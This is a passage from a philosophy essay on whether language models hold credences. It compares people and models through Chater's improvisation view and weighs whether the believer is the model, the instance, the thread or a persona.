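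So both people and models can switch between "yes" and "I'm not sure" depending on how detailed a question is, while their credences stay the same. This is a reason to be careful with experiments that record only yes-or-no answers. But the theory doesn't justify the model's answers in the bridge case, where the figures themselves differ. It assumes one set of credences and determines which beliefs they support. An instance with a credence of 0.8 may believe that the bridge will open, but one with 0.5 can't. We have to decide whether these are two sets of credences or one inconsistent set before we apply the theory.

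### Improvising and following precedent

The psychologist Nick Chater goes furthest in making people seem similar to language models. In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), he argues that people improvise their answers rather than consult a hidden store of beliefs and preferences. In his view, they stay fairly consistent because they remember their earlier answers and follow them, much as judges follow precedent.

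If that is right, we should expect framing effects in people, and the students who stuck to their first answer to the disease problem were following a precedent that the wording had helped to set. This would undermine M2, because memory would anchor a habit of repeating answers rather than a credence that existed before the answers.

Within a conversation, the earlier answers in a model's context work like legal precedents. GPT-4o's answers about latitudes fit this comparison well, since they were far steadier when it could see its first answer. In the bridge case, the model improvised two figures with no common precedent to follow, like judges in different countries hearing similar cases. Neither figure reveals a credence that the model had before it was asked.

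But precedents in the text can't fully explain why a model repeats its answers, because Gemma 3 12B usually gave the same answer again even when its first one was hidden. Chater can reply that past experience shapes how a person improvises, and that training could do the same for a model. This reply narrows his disagreement with Schwitzgebel, who would count a reliable pattern of improvising the same answer as a belief. Anyone who denies that such a pattern is a belief in a model should also deny it for people.

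### How the choice of believer changes the verdict

| Believer | What 0.8 and 0.5 amount to | What its credence could explain |
|---|---|---|
| The model | One believer contradicts itself | Why separate conversations usually agree |
| The instance | Two believers disagree | Later answers in the same conversation |
| The thread | Two believers disagree | Later answers, even after a change of model |
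| A persona in one conversation | Two believers disagree | Later answers until the character changes |
| A persona across conversations | One believer contradicts itself, if the persona is the same | Why conversations with that character agree |

Variation between conversations counts most strongly against the claim that the model itself has a credence. If the answers about the bridge are scattered from 0.2 to 0.9 without any relevant difference in the prompts, it makes little sense to say that the model has a credence of 0.6. The variation doesn't count directly against the claim that each instance has a credence, because each could have a definite one that guides everything it does about the bridge.

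The drawback of attributing a credence to an instance is that it explains nothing in a conversation with only one question and one answer. The instance had no opportunity to show the credence before the question and does nothing with it afterwards, so saying that it answered "80%" because it had a credence of 0.8 adds nothing to the answer. In a longer conversation, a credence can explain more. Suppose an instance that is helping to repair a program becomes fairly sure that the fault is in a certain file. It searches that file first, writes tests for it, and puts off looking elsewhere. A credence of 0.8 then explains several hours of work, even if it disappears when the context does.

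If credences belong only to instances, we also can't explain why separate conversations agree. When 1,000 instances all name Canberra as Australia's capital, we need a common cause, and the obvious one is the weights they share.

We could combine the two levels by saying that the model has conditional credences and each instance has the credence that results from its context. This works well if one user supplies the builder's report and the other doesn't. It fails for the bridge as described, because the information is the same but the results differ. This failure counts against the model's conditional credence, whatever we say about the instances.

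The choice also reveals a gap in the first of the two opposed arguments. L3 is plausible if the believer is the instance, since a different prompt then reaches a different believer. But L5 is about whether the *model* has credences, and even if two instances can disagree because they are different believers, it doesn't follow that the model they share has a view. M1 requires a standing state, which fits the model much better than a brief instance. A defender of models can't treat the instance as the believer to explain the variation and then treat the model as the believer to satisfy M1, unless something like a conditional credence connects the two.

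The same choice arises with people, in a milder form. If a woman gives one answer on Monday and a different one on Tuesday, we could attribute a credence only to the woman as she is on Monday. Her Tuesday answer would then not count against that attribution, but the credence would explain nothing after Monday. In practice we attribute the credence to the woman herself, because one body and a largely continuous memory connect the two days, and we accept that her changes of answer count against the attribution to some extent. A model's weights also connect its conversations, but they can't carry an answer from one conversation to another.
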